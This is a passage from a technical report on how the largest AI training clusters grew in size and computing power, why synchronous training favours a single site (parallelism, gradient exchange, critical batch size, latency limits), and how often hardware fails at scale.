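These rates describe a typical leading system. The chip count of the most powerful system in the same data changed much less regularly. In June 2019 that system was Summit, with about 28,000 chips. Sunway OceanLight led in June 2021 with 108,000, and Frontier, a US government machine, led in 2022 and 2023 with 38,000. By June 2024 one of Meta's clusters led with about 25,000 chips, fewer than Summit had, but they were so much faster that the cluster had seven times Summit's performance. Nine months later Colossus 1 led with 200,000 chips.

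From Summit in January 2019 to Colossus 1 in February 2025, the leading system's chip count grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year and its performance by a factor of 1.9. Both rates are lower than those for the top ten because Summit was unusually large for its time, which left the other top systems more room to grow. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and they note that including them would probably have lowered the growth rates.

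Errors in the opening dates probably matter less. Pilz and colleagues usually date a system by its first public report, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. If the delay stayed about the same, it would shift the whole line right without changing its slope.

### The largest site since August 2024

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted the same kind of line to the computing power of the largest known site at each date and found growth of 3.3 times a year in H100-equivalents, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI says the fit used ten observations. Its published series contains nine up to June 2026, and a fit to those nine gives the same rate.

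To test how data errors could affect the result, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations. Each one randomly varied the capacities and opening dates within their likely errors, identified the record holders again and fitted a new line. The middle 90% of the growth rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, equivalent to doubling times of ten months and five months. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, and it does not account for the possibility that a record-holding site is missing from the data.

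Epoch AI's later corrections to individual sites hardly change the growth rate. They remove Meta's Prometheus from the record holders, raise the estimate for Google's Papillion campus and add Meta's probable site in Hillsboro. A new fit to the seven remaining record holders up to May 2026 gives growth of 3.2 times a year. Including the two expansions of Colossus 2 later in 2026 raises the rate to about 3.5 times a year.

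### Why the two rates differ

The difference between 2.5 and 3.3 is weak evidence that growth sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's simulated range includes 2.5, and much of the difference comes from the studies covering different systems.

Epoch AI's record holders all belong to companies, while Pilz and colleagues' top ten includes government and university machines. The performance of leading public systems grew by a factor of only 1.9 a year. At 8-bit precision, the number of chips in these systems grew by a factor of 1.2 a year (interval 0.96 to 1.49), so the number may not have grown at all.

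Epoch AI also measures performance at 8-bit precision, so its estimate is closest to the last column of the table from Pilz and colleagues, where performance grew 3.2 times a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's rate. This column starts only in July 2021, when enough systems supported 8-bit arithmetic. The later start probably explains more of the difference between the two company columns than the number format does, because performance per chip grew at about the same rate in both formats. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of chips.

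Company-owned clusters therefore seem to have grown about threefold a year since 2021. The record since August 2024 is consistent with that trend continuing.

Two other published growth rates cover more than the size of the largest clusters. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That figure covers new chips at all sites. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but training compute depends on the length of a run as well as cluster size.

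### Chip counts from 2023 to 2025

Neither study gives a growth rate for the number of chips at the largest site from 2023 to 2025, but it can be calculated from the counts in the previous sections. The usual starting point is the cluster that trained GPT-4, which had up to 25,000 A100s at the beginning of 2023.

Colossus 1 had 200,000 GPUs on 17 February 2025, 2.13 years later:

(200,000 ÷ 25,000)<sup>1 ÷ 2.13</sup> = 8<sup>0.47</sup> ≈ 2.7 times a year.

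By the end of 2025, after three full years, the largest number of NVIDIA GPUs on one site had risen only to 230,000:

(230,000 ÷ 25,000)<sup>1 ÷ 3</sup> = 9.2<sup>0.33</sup> ≈ 2.1 times a year.

If chips from other makers count too, the largest site was New Carlisle, with an estimated 718,000 Trainium2 chips:

(718,000 ÷ 25,000)<sup>1 ÷ 3</sup> = 28.7<sup>0.33</sup> ≈ 3.1 times a year.

Simply moving the end date by ten months lowers the rate from 2.7 to 2.1, and including Trainium2 raises it to 3.1.

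The starting point matters just as much. Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers dates OpenAI's cluster to April 2022, because training took about three months and ended that August. The cluster may also have had only 20,000 chips. January 2023 is still a reasonable starting point for measuring three-year growth, because the cluster was in place by then, but it leaves out the preceding months, when the record did not change.

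The third calculation has a more serious problem, because it includes Amazon's chips at the end but omits Google's at the start. The same list includes 32,768 TPU v4 chips at a Google site in Oklahoma in May 2022 and 37,632 AMD GPUs in Frontier. Epoch AI's later estimates for Papillion are much higher, at about 115,000 TPU v4 chips in January 2023.

The next table shows how the annual growth factor changes with the starting point.

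| Starting point | NVIDIA only, to February 2025 (200,000) | NVIDIA only, to December 2025 (230,000) | Any maker, to December 2025 (718,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 A100s in January 2023 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 20,000 A100s in January 2023 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 25,000 A100s in April 2022 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 32,768 TPUs in Oklahoma, January 2023 | – | – | 2.8 |
| 37,632 AMD GPUs in Frontier, January 2023 | – | – | 2.7 |
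| 115,000 TPUs at Papillion, January 2023 | – | – | 1.8 |

If the Papillion estimate is right, the last row is the fairest comparison across all makers. Its rate of 1.8 is not far above the 1.6 of the top-ten trend. But the estimate is based on the size of a building and an assumption about which chips Google installed, so it could be far off. The NVIDIA figures are better documented, and their rate of 2.1 is the most useful one for 2023 to 2025 because it covers one company's chips over the whole period. That rate also matches the growth in chip numbers that Pilz and colleagues found for company-owned systems at 8-bit precision.

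The definition of an AI chip can affect the record. Epoch AI's list includes an unnamed public system in China, dated December 2023, with about 200,000 chips and no performance figure. If those chips counted as AI accelerators, Colossus 1 would have matched an existing record in February 2025 rather than set a new one.

Computing power grew faster than chip counts over the same three years. Epoch AI lists the GPT-4 cluster at about 7,900 H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle had 471,000 in December 2025, a growth rate of 3.9 times a year. The rate is 2.8 times a year if the starting point is instead Papillion, which had an estimated 21,000 H100-equivalents in January 2023.

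### A staircase, not a curve

A site's capacity rises when a new building or hall opens, and the record then stays flat until the next opening. Because there are so few increases, the growth rate depends heavily on the start and end dates of the measurement.

Growth was fastest around the launch of Colossus 1. Meta announced its clusters of 24,576 H100s in March 2024, and eleven months later Colossus 1 had 200,000 GPUs, an annualized growth rate of more than 9x. From then until December 2025, the largest number of NVIDIA GPUs at a single site grew by only 1.2x a year.

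The measured growth rate can also change a lot if the end date shifts by one day. Epoch AI dates New Carlisle's expansion to 23 December 2025, though nobody knows the true opening date to within a month. From the launch of Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 22 December 2025, when the record was still Fairwater Atlanta's 388,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the largest cluster grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. Moving the end date to 23 December raises that to 3.3.

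Another problem with using the chip count of the most powerful site is that the count can fall when a new generation of chips arrives. In Epoch AI's list, which has little information on Google's sites, a Tesla cluster of 10,000 H100s overtook the GPT-4 cluster in August 2023 despite having fewer than half as many chips. Microsoft's Eagle took the lead in November with 14,400 H100s, followed by Meta's two clusters. In late August 2024 the cloud company CoreWeave announced clusters of up to 42,000 H200s, and Colossus 1 passed them five days later. From the Tesla cluster to Colossus 1 in February 2025, the chip count of the most powerful site grew by a factor of 7.6 per year.

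The data up to the end of 2025 does not make clear whether growth was exponential or linear. From September 2024 to December 2025, the record rose from 100,000 to 471,000 H100-equivalents, with steps at 200,000, 300,000 and 388,000 in between. A straight line between the end points, with the same number of chips added each month, is within about 15% of all three intermediate records. An exponential curve through the same end points fits about equally well. Both differ from the records by less than the likely error in the estimates.

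The two curves separate in 2026. Extended to early December, the straight line reaches about 740,000 H100-equivalents and the exponential about 1.45 million. Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million, so the exponential has so far fit better. The close match is partly luck, because in early June 2026, just before Colossus 2 expanded, the record was 686,000, about midway between the two curves.

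The same expansion also raised the growth rate for NVIDIA GPUs. Just before it, the largest count was still 230,000, which meant growth of 1.9 times a year since January 2023. The 440,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 raised the rate to 2.3 times a year, and the 583,000 estimated for December 2026 put it at 2.2. The slow growth in NVIDIA chip counts during 2025 was therefore a pause between large expansions, and the longer-term rate is again close to 2.1 times a year.

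### More chips or better chips?

A site's growth in computing power equals its growth in number of chips multiplied by its growth in computing power per chip. The table compares later record holders with Colossus 1 in February 2025, when it had 200,000 chips and 200,000 H100-equivalents of computing power.

| Later site | Computing power | Number of chips | Computing power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
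| Fairwater Atlanta, October 2025 | × 1.94 | × 0.77 | × 2.53 |
| New Carlisle, December 2025 | × 2.36 | × 3.59 | × 0.66 |
| Colossus 2, December 2026 | × 7.4 | × 2.9 | × 2.53 |

In 2025, how fast the largest clusters grew depended on the company. Atlanta's lead over Colossus 1 came entirely from better chips, while New Carlisle's came entirely from having more chips.

Colossus 2 used both more chips and better chips. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms give each one's share of the growth. By this measure, more chips account for 54% of the increase since February 2025 and better chips for 46%, close to the equal split that Pilz and colleagues found for the top ten since 2019. The shares are 62% and 38% if the starting point is instead Meta's 129,000 H100s at the end of 2024.

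Much of the contribution from better chips comes from the two dies in each Blackwell GPU. If each die counted as a chip, Colossus 2 would have 5.8 times as many chips as Colossus 1 had in February 2025, and faster dies would explain only about 12% of the growth.

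## Why does synchronous training favour a single site?

In synchronous training, all the chips exchange results before every update of the model. Some of this traffic is so heavy and frequent that it has to stay within a server or rack. The rest can cross a campus, but adding chips shortens each step and leaves less time for the exchange. A developer can lengthen the steps by using larger batches, but only until the extra data in each batch stops helping the model learn.

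### One training step

As Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros reported in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024), the developers of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok all trained their models synchronously. A step has four stages:

1. In the forward pass, several identical copies of the model each process a different part of the batch and predict the next piece of text at every position.
2. In the backward pass, the chips work back from the prediction errors through the layers of the network to calculate the gradient, which has one number per parameter and shows how to adjust it.
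3. In an operation called an all-reduce, the chips add up the gradients from all the copies and return the total to each of them.
4. Each copy uses the total to update its parameters. The copies began the step with the same parameters and make the same changes, so they stay identical.

The chips can start adding up the gradients of the last layers while still calculating those of the earlier ones. But each update needs the complete total across all chips, so a chip that runs 10% slower than the rest slows the whole run by 10%.

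Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, shows how long a step takes. For most of its training, Meta used batches of 2,048 sequences of text with 8,192 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each token takes about two FLOP per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so one step takes

6 × 405 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 16.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 4.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

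*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports that each of the 16,384 H100s achieved 400 teraFLOP/s, about 40% of its 16-bit peak. A step therefore took

4.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> ÷ (16,384 × 4.0 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 6.2 seconds.

The whole run took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. With this batch size throughout, that would be about 930,000 steps, or 67 days without interruptions.

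### Three ways to divide the work

An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, far too little for a model of this size. Patel and Nishball estimate that a model with 1.8 trillion parameters needs up to 10.8 terabytes (TB) for the parameters and the running averages that training keeps for them. At the same 6 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B would need 2.4 TB, enough to fill the memory of 30 H100s before counting any intermediate results. Developers therefore have to spread each copy of the model over many chips, using several methods together.

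Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several chips, which work on the layer at the same time. Each chip computes only a partial result, and the chips have to combine these results before they can go on to the next part of the network.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of whole layers. A chip passes its output to the chip that holds the next group, as on an assembly line. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage of the line would be working at any time, so developers cut it into microbatches that follow one another. In a simple schedule with *p* stages and *m* microbatches, the chips are idle for a share of the time equal to

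**(*p* − 1) ÷ (*p* − 1 + *m*).**

Data parallelism copies the whole arrangement and gives each copy a different part of the batch. The copies only have to exchange gradients.

Meta split each copy of the model into 16 pipeline stages, with eight GPUs per stage for tensor parallelism, so one copy occupied 128 GPUs. It ran 128 copies, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. Each copy handled 16 sequences per step. If each sequence had been a separate microbatch in a simple pipeline, the GPUs would have been idle 48% of the time (15/31). Meta reduced the idle time by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers, so that each microbatch passed through the pipeline several times. With eight groups per GPU, the idle share would be about 10%.

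The next table estimates the traffic for this set-up, using formulas from *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) and assuming 16-bit numbers throughout. The table doubles the paper's figure for tensor-parallel traffic because an ordinary language model has two tensor-parallel exchanges per layer in each direction, while the paper's simplified model has one.

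| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Data received per GPU per step | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | About 500 times per step | 240 GB | Inside a server |
| Pipeline parallelism | Output of a group of layers | At least twice per microbatch | 1 GB (8.5 GB with eight groups per GPU) | Between servers in one island |
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | 12.6 GB | Between islands |

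Tensor parallelism has to stay inside the server, where NVIDIA's NVLink connections are about nine times as fast as the 400-gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) network outside. The 240 GB take about half a second over NVLink but would take 4.7 seconds over the outside network, three-quarters of the whole step, and the chips would be mostly idle while they waited. Long distances would add even more delay. A signal in optical fibre needs 43 milliseconds for the round trip between the US coasts, according to Patel and colleagues, so 500 exchanges would add at least 22 seconds to a 6-second step.

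Data parallelism is the method that covers the longest distances because it tolerates delay, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The chips can fetch parameters and add up gradients in the background while they compute. In a pipeline, a chip may have to wait for its neighbour's output before it can do anything. Patel and Nishball's explanation is that data parallelism has the lowest communication volume, but in Meta's set-up pipeline parallelism moves less data.

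Many newer models also use a fourth method, expert parallelism. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer. Meta's engineers found that only part of this traffic overlaps with computation, and the rest adds delay (Si, Balaji and colleagues, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, 2025). Like pipeline traffic, this is a reason to keep the chips that run each copy of the model close together.

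### From the server to the campus

The network for Llama 3.1 405B had the same layered structure as the traffic. Each rack held two eight-GPU servers connected to one switch. A second layer of switches joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, which could all communicate at full speed at once. A third layer joined eight pods in one building, 24,576 GPUs in all, but with only a seventh of the bandwidth. One copy of the model fitted into eight racks, so a pod had room for 24 copies. Meta could therefore keep tensor and pipeline traffic within the pods, and it designed its software to send as little as possible between them.

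In Patel and Nishball's four-island design for 100,000 GPUs, the 24,576 GPUs within each island communicate at full speed, again with a seventh of that bandwidth between islands. This takes three layers of switches inside each island and a fourth between them. Full speed everywhere would cost far too much, because each added layer needs more optical transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals into light and back.

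Short distances save money at every layer because the price of optical links rises tenfold or more with their reach. Copper cables are cheaper still but reach less than 3 metres. In a cluster of this size, connecting the GPUs to the first layer of switches takes 98,304 transceivers if the switches are in other racks. Putting the switches in the same racks as the GPUs allows copper cables to replace all of these transceivers. Copper is also more reliable and uses less power. One InfiniBand switch draws 747 watts with copper cables and up to 1,500 watts with optical ones.

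Some companies avoid the fourth layer. Patel and Nishball mention a major firm that connects its islands through the ordinary data-centre network, which already links the buildings. The gradients then share that network with the training data that the servers are loading, which can slow them down, and any delay holds up every chip.

A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often needs several buildings, according to Si and colleagues. When Meta went beyond that size for Llama 4, it raised the bandwidth between zones of the network from a seventh of the full rate to 1/2.8, or about 36%, and provided the same rate between neighbouring buildings.

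More bandwidth did not remove the delays. Messages between racks in the same zone took 7 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack, those between zones 15 times as long, and those between buildings 30 times as long. NVIDIA's standard communication software performed poorly with these delays because it sent data in small pieces and waited for go-ahead signals from the receiver along the way. Across buildings, even the gradient exchange slowed down. Meta wrote its own software, which copies data directly between GPUs' memories and allows more data to be in transit on longer links. It shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%. A training cluster can evidently span several buildings, but at this scale even a few hundred metres of distance required special software.

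### The same batch on 100,000 chips

The usual way to add up gradients is a ring all-reduce. Suppose *n* chips each hold a list of numbers, and each chip needs the sum of all the lists. The chips form a ring and cut their lists into *n* pieces. In each round, every chip sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. After *n* − 1 rounds, each chip has the complete sum for one piece. The chips then need another *n* − 1 rounds to pass the finished pieces around the ring. Since each round moves 1/*n* of the list, every chip receives

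**2(*n* − 1) ÷ *n* × the size of the list.**

In a large ring, each chip sends almost exactly twice the size of the list, however many chips take part. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph prove that chips cannot send less than this on average if they add the numbers by passing partial sums to one another. With *n* chips, each number in the list requires at least *n* − 1 messages before any chip has the full sum, and another *n* − 1 to send that sum to the others. Switches that do some of the adding can cut the traffic to the GPUs by about half.

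In Meta's set-up, each GPU is responsible for 1/128 of the parameters. That is 3.2 billion gradients, or 6.3 GB in 16-bit numbers. With 128 copies, each GPU receives

2 × 127 ÷ 128 × 6.3 GB ≈ 12.6 GB.

A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB per second, so the all-reduce takes about 0.25 seconds at full speed. But Meta summed its gradients in 32-bit numbers for accuracy, which raises the volume to about 19 GB and the time to 0.38 seconds.

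The table compares this with a cluster of 100,000 H100s that trains the same model with the same batch. It assumes that each GPU still achieves 400 teraFLOP/s.

| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | 128 | 781 |
| Sequences per copy per step | 16 | 2.6 |
| Computing time per step | 6.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Gradient data received per GPU | 12.6 GB | 12.6 GB |
| Time for the all-reduce at 400 Gb/s | 0.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
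| All-reduce time as a share of computing time | 4% | 25% |

The larger cluster computes six times as fast, but the gradients it must exchange are the same size. If the chips stopped computing during the exchange, each step would take about 1.27 seconds on 100,000 GPUs and 0.35 seconds on a million. Ten times as many chips would then make training only 3.6 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that more workers cannot speed up eventually limits the speed of the whole job.

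Overlapping the exchange with computation makes the problem less severe. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 0.7 seconds on 100,000 GPUs, so in principle the chips could finish most of a 0.25-second exchange while it runs.

The slow links between islands also need not delay training much. If all the gradient traffic crossed them at a seventh of full speed, the all-reduce would take 1.8 seconds, longer than the step itself. But the chips can first add up the gradients within each island and divide the result among that island's copies, so each GPU exchanges only its share with the other islands. With four islands of 192 copies each, a GPU receives about 50 megabytes per step from outside its island, which takes 7 milliseconds even at the lower speed. The volume of gradients is therefore a fairly weak argument for a single site, and training across campuses takes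 advantage of this.

The small number of sequences per copy is a bigger problem. On 100,000 GPUs, each copy would have two or three sequences to feed through 16 pipeline stages. In a simple schedule, the GPUs would be idle about 85% of the time and could not reach the assumed 400 teraFLOP/s. The developer could use fewer stages and more tensor parallelism, but that would send the heaviest traffic between servers. Meta had a mild form of this problem when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs without enlarging the batch. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes to the smaller number of sequences per copy.

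### Why not use larger batches?

The obvious solution is to enlarge the batch along with the cluster. With 16 sequences for each of 781 copies, the batch would be 102 million tokens. Each step would again take 6.2 seconds, with 4% of that time spent on the all-reduce. If each step made six times as much progress, the run would need about a sixth as many steps.

The gradient from one batch is an estimate based on a sample of the training text. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, so the developer can safely make larger changes to the parameters in one step. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, a larger batch requires more computation but hardly improves the step.

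Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a definition based on how much data and how many steps a model needs to reach a given error. If *B* is the batch size and *B*<sub>crit</sub> the critical batch size, then

**tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + *B* ÷ *B*<sub>crit</sub>)**

**steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + *B*<sub>crit</sub> ÷ *B*).**

| Batch size | Tokens needed, relative to the minimum | Steps needed, relative to the minimum |
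|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 × critical | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 × critical | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × critical | 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 × critical | 11 | 1.1 |

Enlarging a small batch takes relatively little extra computation. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 times the critical size cuts the number of training steps by nearly three-quarters and takes 36% more tokens. Going from the critical size to four times that size cuts the steps by only 38% and takes 2.5 times as many tokens, and therefore 2.5 times as much computation.

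The critical batch size for the biggest models is uncertain. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it for two small language models in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved versions of the models from various points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens with a range of batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably increase the error. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 16.8 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens), the same as Meta's batch for Llama 3.1 405B. The tests were deliberately short, and longer ones might have given a higher value.

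These measurements suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them as training proceeds. Merrill and colleagues tried this on a model with 1 billion parameters. Their run took 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly lower error.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and does not depend on the size of the model. They also quote a formula by Zhang and colleagues, 22.9 × (training tokens)<sup>0.47</sup>, for the batch size at which training needs 20% more tokens than the minimum, rather than twice as many. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 36 million tokens, which corresponds to a critical batch size of about 180 million in the equations above. Training with a batch of 102 million tokens would then take about 43% more tokens than training with Meta's batch of 16.8 million,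 so a cluster six times as large would train the model a little over four times as fast. This is a rough estimate, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to a model with only 302 million parameters.

If the critical batch size levels off, adding chips to a cluster soon stops being worthwhile. If it grows with the data, batches can grow too, although more slowly than the clusters. Merrill and colleagues could not say whether their curve is compatible with the growth that others found.

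Developers have used larger batches since then. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a run whose batch grew in six steps from 1 million to 25 million tokens over about 2 trillion tokens of training. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the classic theory of the critical batch size no longer holds for current training methods, but still finds that the most efficient batch size rises as the error falls.

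The strongest evidence that the limit can be raised comes from an NVIDIA study, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. The most common one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Two newer ones, Muon and SOAP, take account of how the parameters in a matrix are related. On mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, results with AdamW got worse beyond the critical batch size, while Muon and SOAP remained efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

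That is almost exactly the batch size that 100,000 H100s would need in the example above. The model's mixture-of-experts design probably helped, because each expert sees only part of the batch. If every token goes to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert about 3 million. The result may not hold for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

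### Where utilisation falls, and the latency wall

Larger clusters usually train larger models, which need more arithmetic per token. This lengthens each step, but not enough to cancel the effect of adding chips. Under Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, a developer with 100 times as much compute trains a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens. To finish in the same time, the cluster has to be 100 times as fast. If the batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, it roughly doubles, and the arithmetic in each step grows only about 21-fold. Spread over 100 times as many chips of the same type, that leaves each chip with about a fifth as much work per step as before.

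Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation to find out when this becomes a serious problem. For a training run of a given size, it searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in time and the best mix of parallelism. Their baseline makes these assumptions:

- The run lasts three months, on H100s in servers of eight with InfiniBand between the servers.
- The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter.
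- The batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, reaching about 27 million tokens for a run of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.
- The number of layers grows slowly with the size of the model.
- No chip ever fails, and nearly all the work is multiplication of large matrices.

In this model, H100s achieve less than 80% of the utilisation a single GPU can sustain once a training run exceeds about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, the limit is 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The older A100 has a slightly higher limit for ordinary models, 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, because the H100 does arithmetic much faster but its connections have not improved as much.

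Utilisation falls because dividing a matrix multiplication into smaller pieces reduces the arithmetic in each piece more than the data that must be moved for it. Halving all three dimensions leaves an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. Below a certain size, moving the numbers, whether within a GPU or between GPUs, takes longer than multiplying them. An H100 working in 8-bit numbers needs matrices of roughly 900 by 900 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

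A developer could accept low utilisation and go on adding chips, but delays eventually set a hard limit, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the latency wall. In their model, each layer takes two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two delays of equal length in the backward pass, one after another. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, about half of it to start the operation on the GPU and half for the network. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through an example with 120 layers, in which the shortest possible step is

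4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds.

About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per batch and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has roughly 400 trillion parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Training a larger model in the same time would require changes to the hardware or the method, not just more chips.

Between 2023 and 2025, training stayed on single sites because of bandwidth, the cost of long links and the size of the batch, rather than latency in this sense. By the same formula, the shortest possible step for Llama 3.1 405B is 4.5 milliseconds, and the real one took more than a thousand times as long.

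Both estimates are very sensitive to their assumptions. They rise with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so a batch twice as large allows a run four times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their simplified formulas accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The table shows how other assumptions change the point at which utilisation falls.

| Assumption | Training compute at which utilisation falls (FLOP) |
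|---|---|
| Baseline with H100s | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| NVLink speed everywhere and ten times shorter delays | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Batch size grows as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Batch size grows as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, found | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |

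The result for Zhang and colleagues' formula comes from a revision that Epoch AI made almost immediately, because their study appeared days before the simulation. For a run of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the formula as Epoch AI quotes it gives a batch of about 105 million tokens, close to the largest that Khona and colleagues tested. For 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP it gives about 340 million, so that limit still depends on extrapolation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the DeepSeek result rather optimistic.

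Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* separately estimates the latency wall at 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. The estimate assumes a nine-month run and batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured size for GPT-4. It also assumes four multiplications per layer instead of two, and longer delays when tensor parallelism extends over several servers.

By late 2026, the largest site, Colossus 2, had an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents. If SpaceXAI used all of it for one 90-day run at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, nearly half the original utilisation limit of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The baseline for that limit assumes 2024 technology. Colossus 2 uses newer GPUs in racks that extend NVLink from 8 GPUs to 72, and the newer optimisers work with batches about four times the size that the baseline assumes at this scale. In the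 simplified formulas, the larger batches alone would raise the limit to about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, more than 30 times what Colossus 2 could perform in those 90 days.

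## How does a training run survive constant hardware failure?

A large training run survives hardware failures by saving its progress often, swapping broken servers for spares and restarting. With 100,000 GPUs, this wastes a lot of GPU time, because something fails every 18 to 50 minutes and a restart can take 10 minutes. Meta has developed an alternative in which most of the GPUs keep training while the others recover, and has tested it on 98,000 H100s.

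### Why one failure stops every chip

In synchronous training, every update needs gradients from all the chips, so one failed chip soon stalls the others. They usually can't continue without it, because it holds part of the model and the communication software fixes the list of participants when the job starts. The operator has to stop the job, replace the faulty hardware, reconnect all the chips and reload the last saved state.

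A failure usually disables a whole server. The eight GPUs in a server share the work on each layer, so Patel and Nishball count the entire server as lost if one GPU, network card or optical transceiver fails.

A cluster therefore can't do as much work as it could if all its GPUs ran without interruption. Some are broken, some are kept as spares, and the rest lose time whenever the run stops.

### How often large clusters fail

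Meta logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of its Llama 3.1 405B run on 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours. The often-quoted figure of 2.78 hours also counts 47 planned stops. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause | Llama 3.1, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
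|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Other GPU faults and corrupted data | 48 (11%) | 46 (7%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe links | not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Everything else | 30 (7%) | 179 (26%) |
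| Total | 419 | 678 |

Meta attributed 58.7% of the Llama 3.1 interruptions to GPUs, but its own counts add up to 268 of 419, or 64%.

The later job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3.1. Meta had become better at removing GPUs with computing faults, and memory errors replaced those faults as the main cause of interruptions. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study that found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often on H100s as on the older A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory.

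If GPUs fail independently, and at the same average rate in a larger cluster, then

**time between failures = average time to failure per GPU ÷ number of GPUs.**

The Llama 3.1 log shows one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, or one every 5.8 years for each GPU. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, and one of 200,000, the size of Colossus 1 in February 2025, would have one every 15 minutes. The 100,000-GPU cluster would have about a 14% chance of running for an hour without a failure.

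The assumption of independence seems reasonable for most faults. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes simultaneous failures of several servers as extremely rare. Power cuts and failed switches are exceptions, since they can stop many servers at once. A larger cluster may also have problems that never appear in a smaller one, which would make failures more frequent than the formula predicts.

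Published estimates for 100,000 GPUs differ by almost a factor of three.

| Basis | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, scaled up | 50 minutes |
| Llama 3.1, scaled up | 30 minutes |
| Network links alone, Patel and Nishball | 26 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues | 18 minutes |

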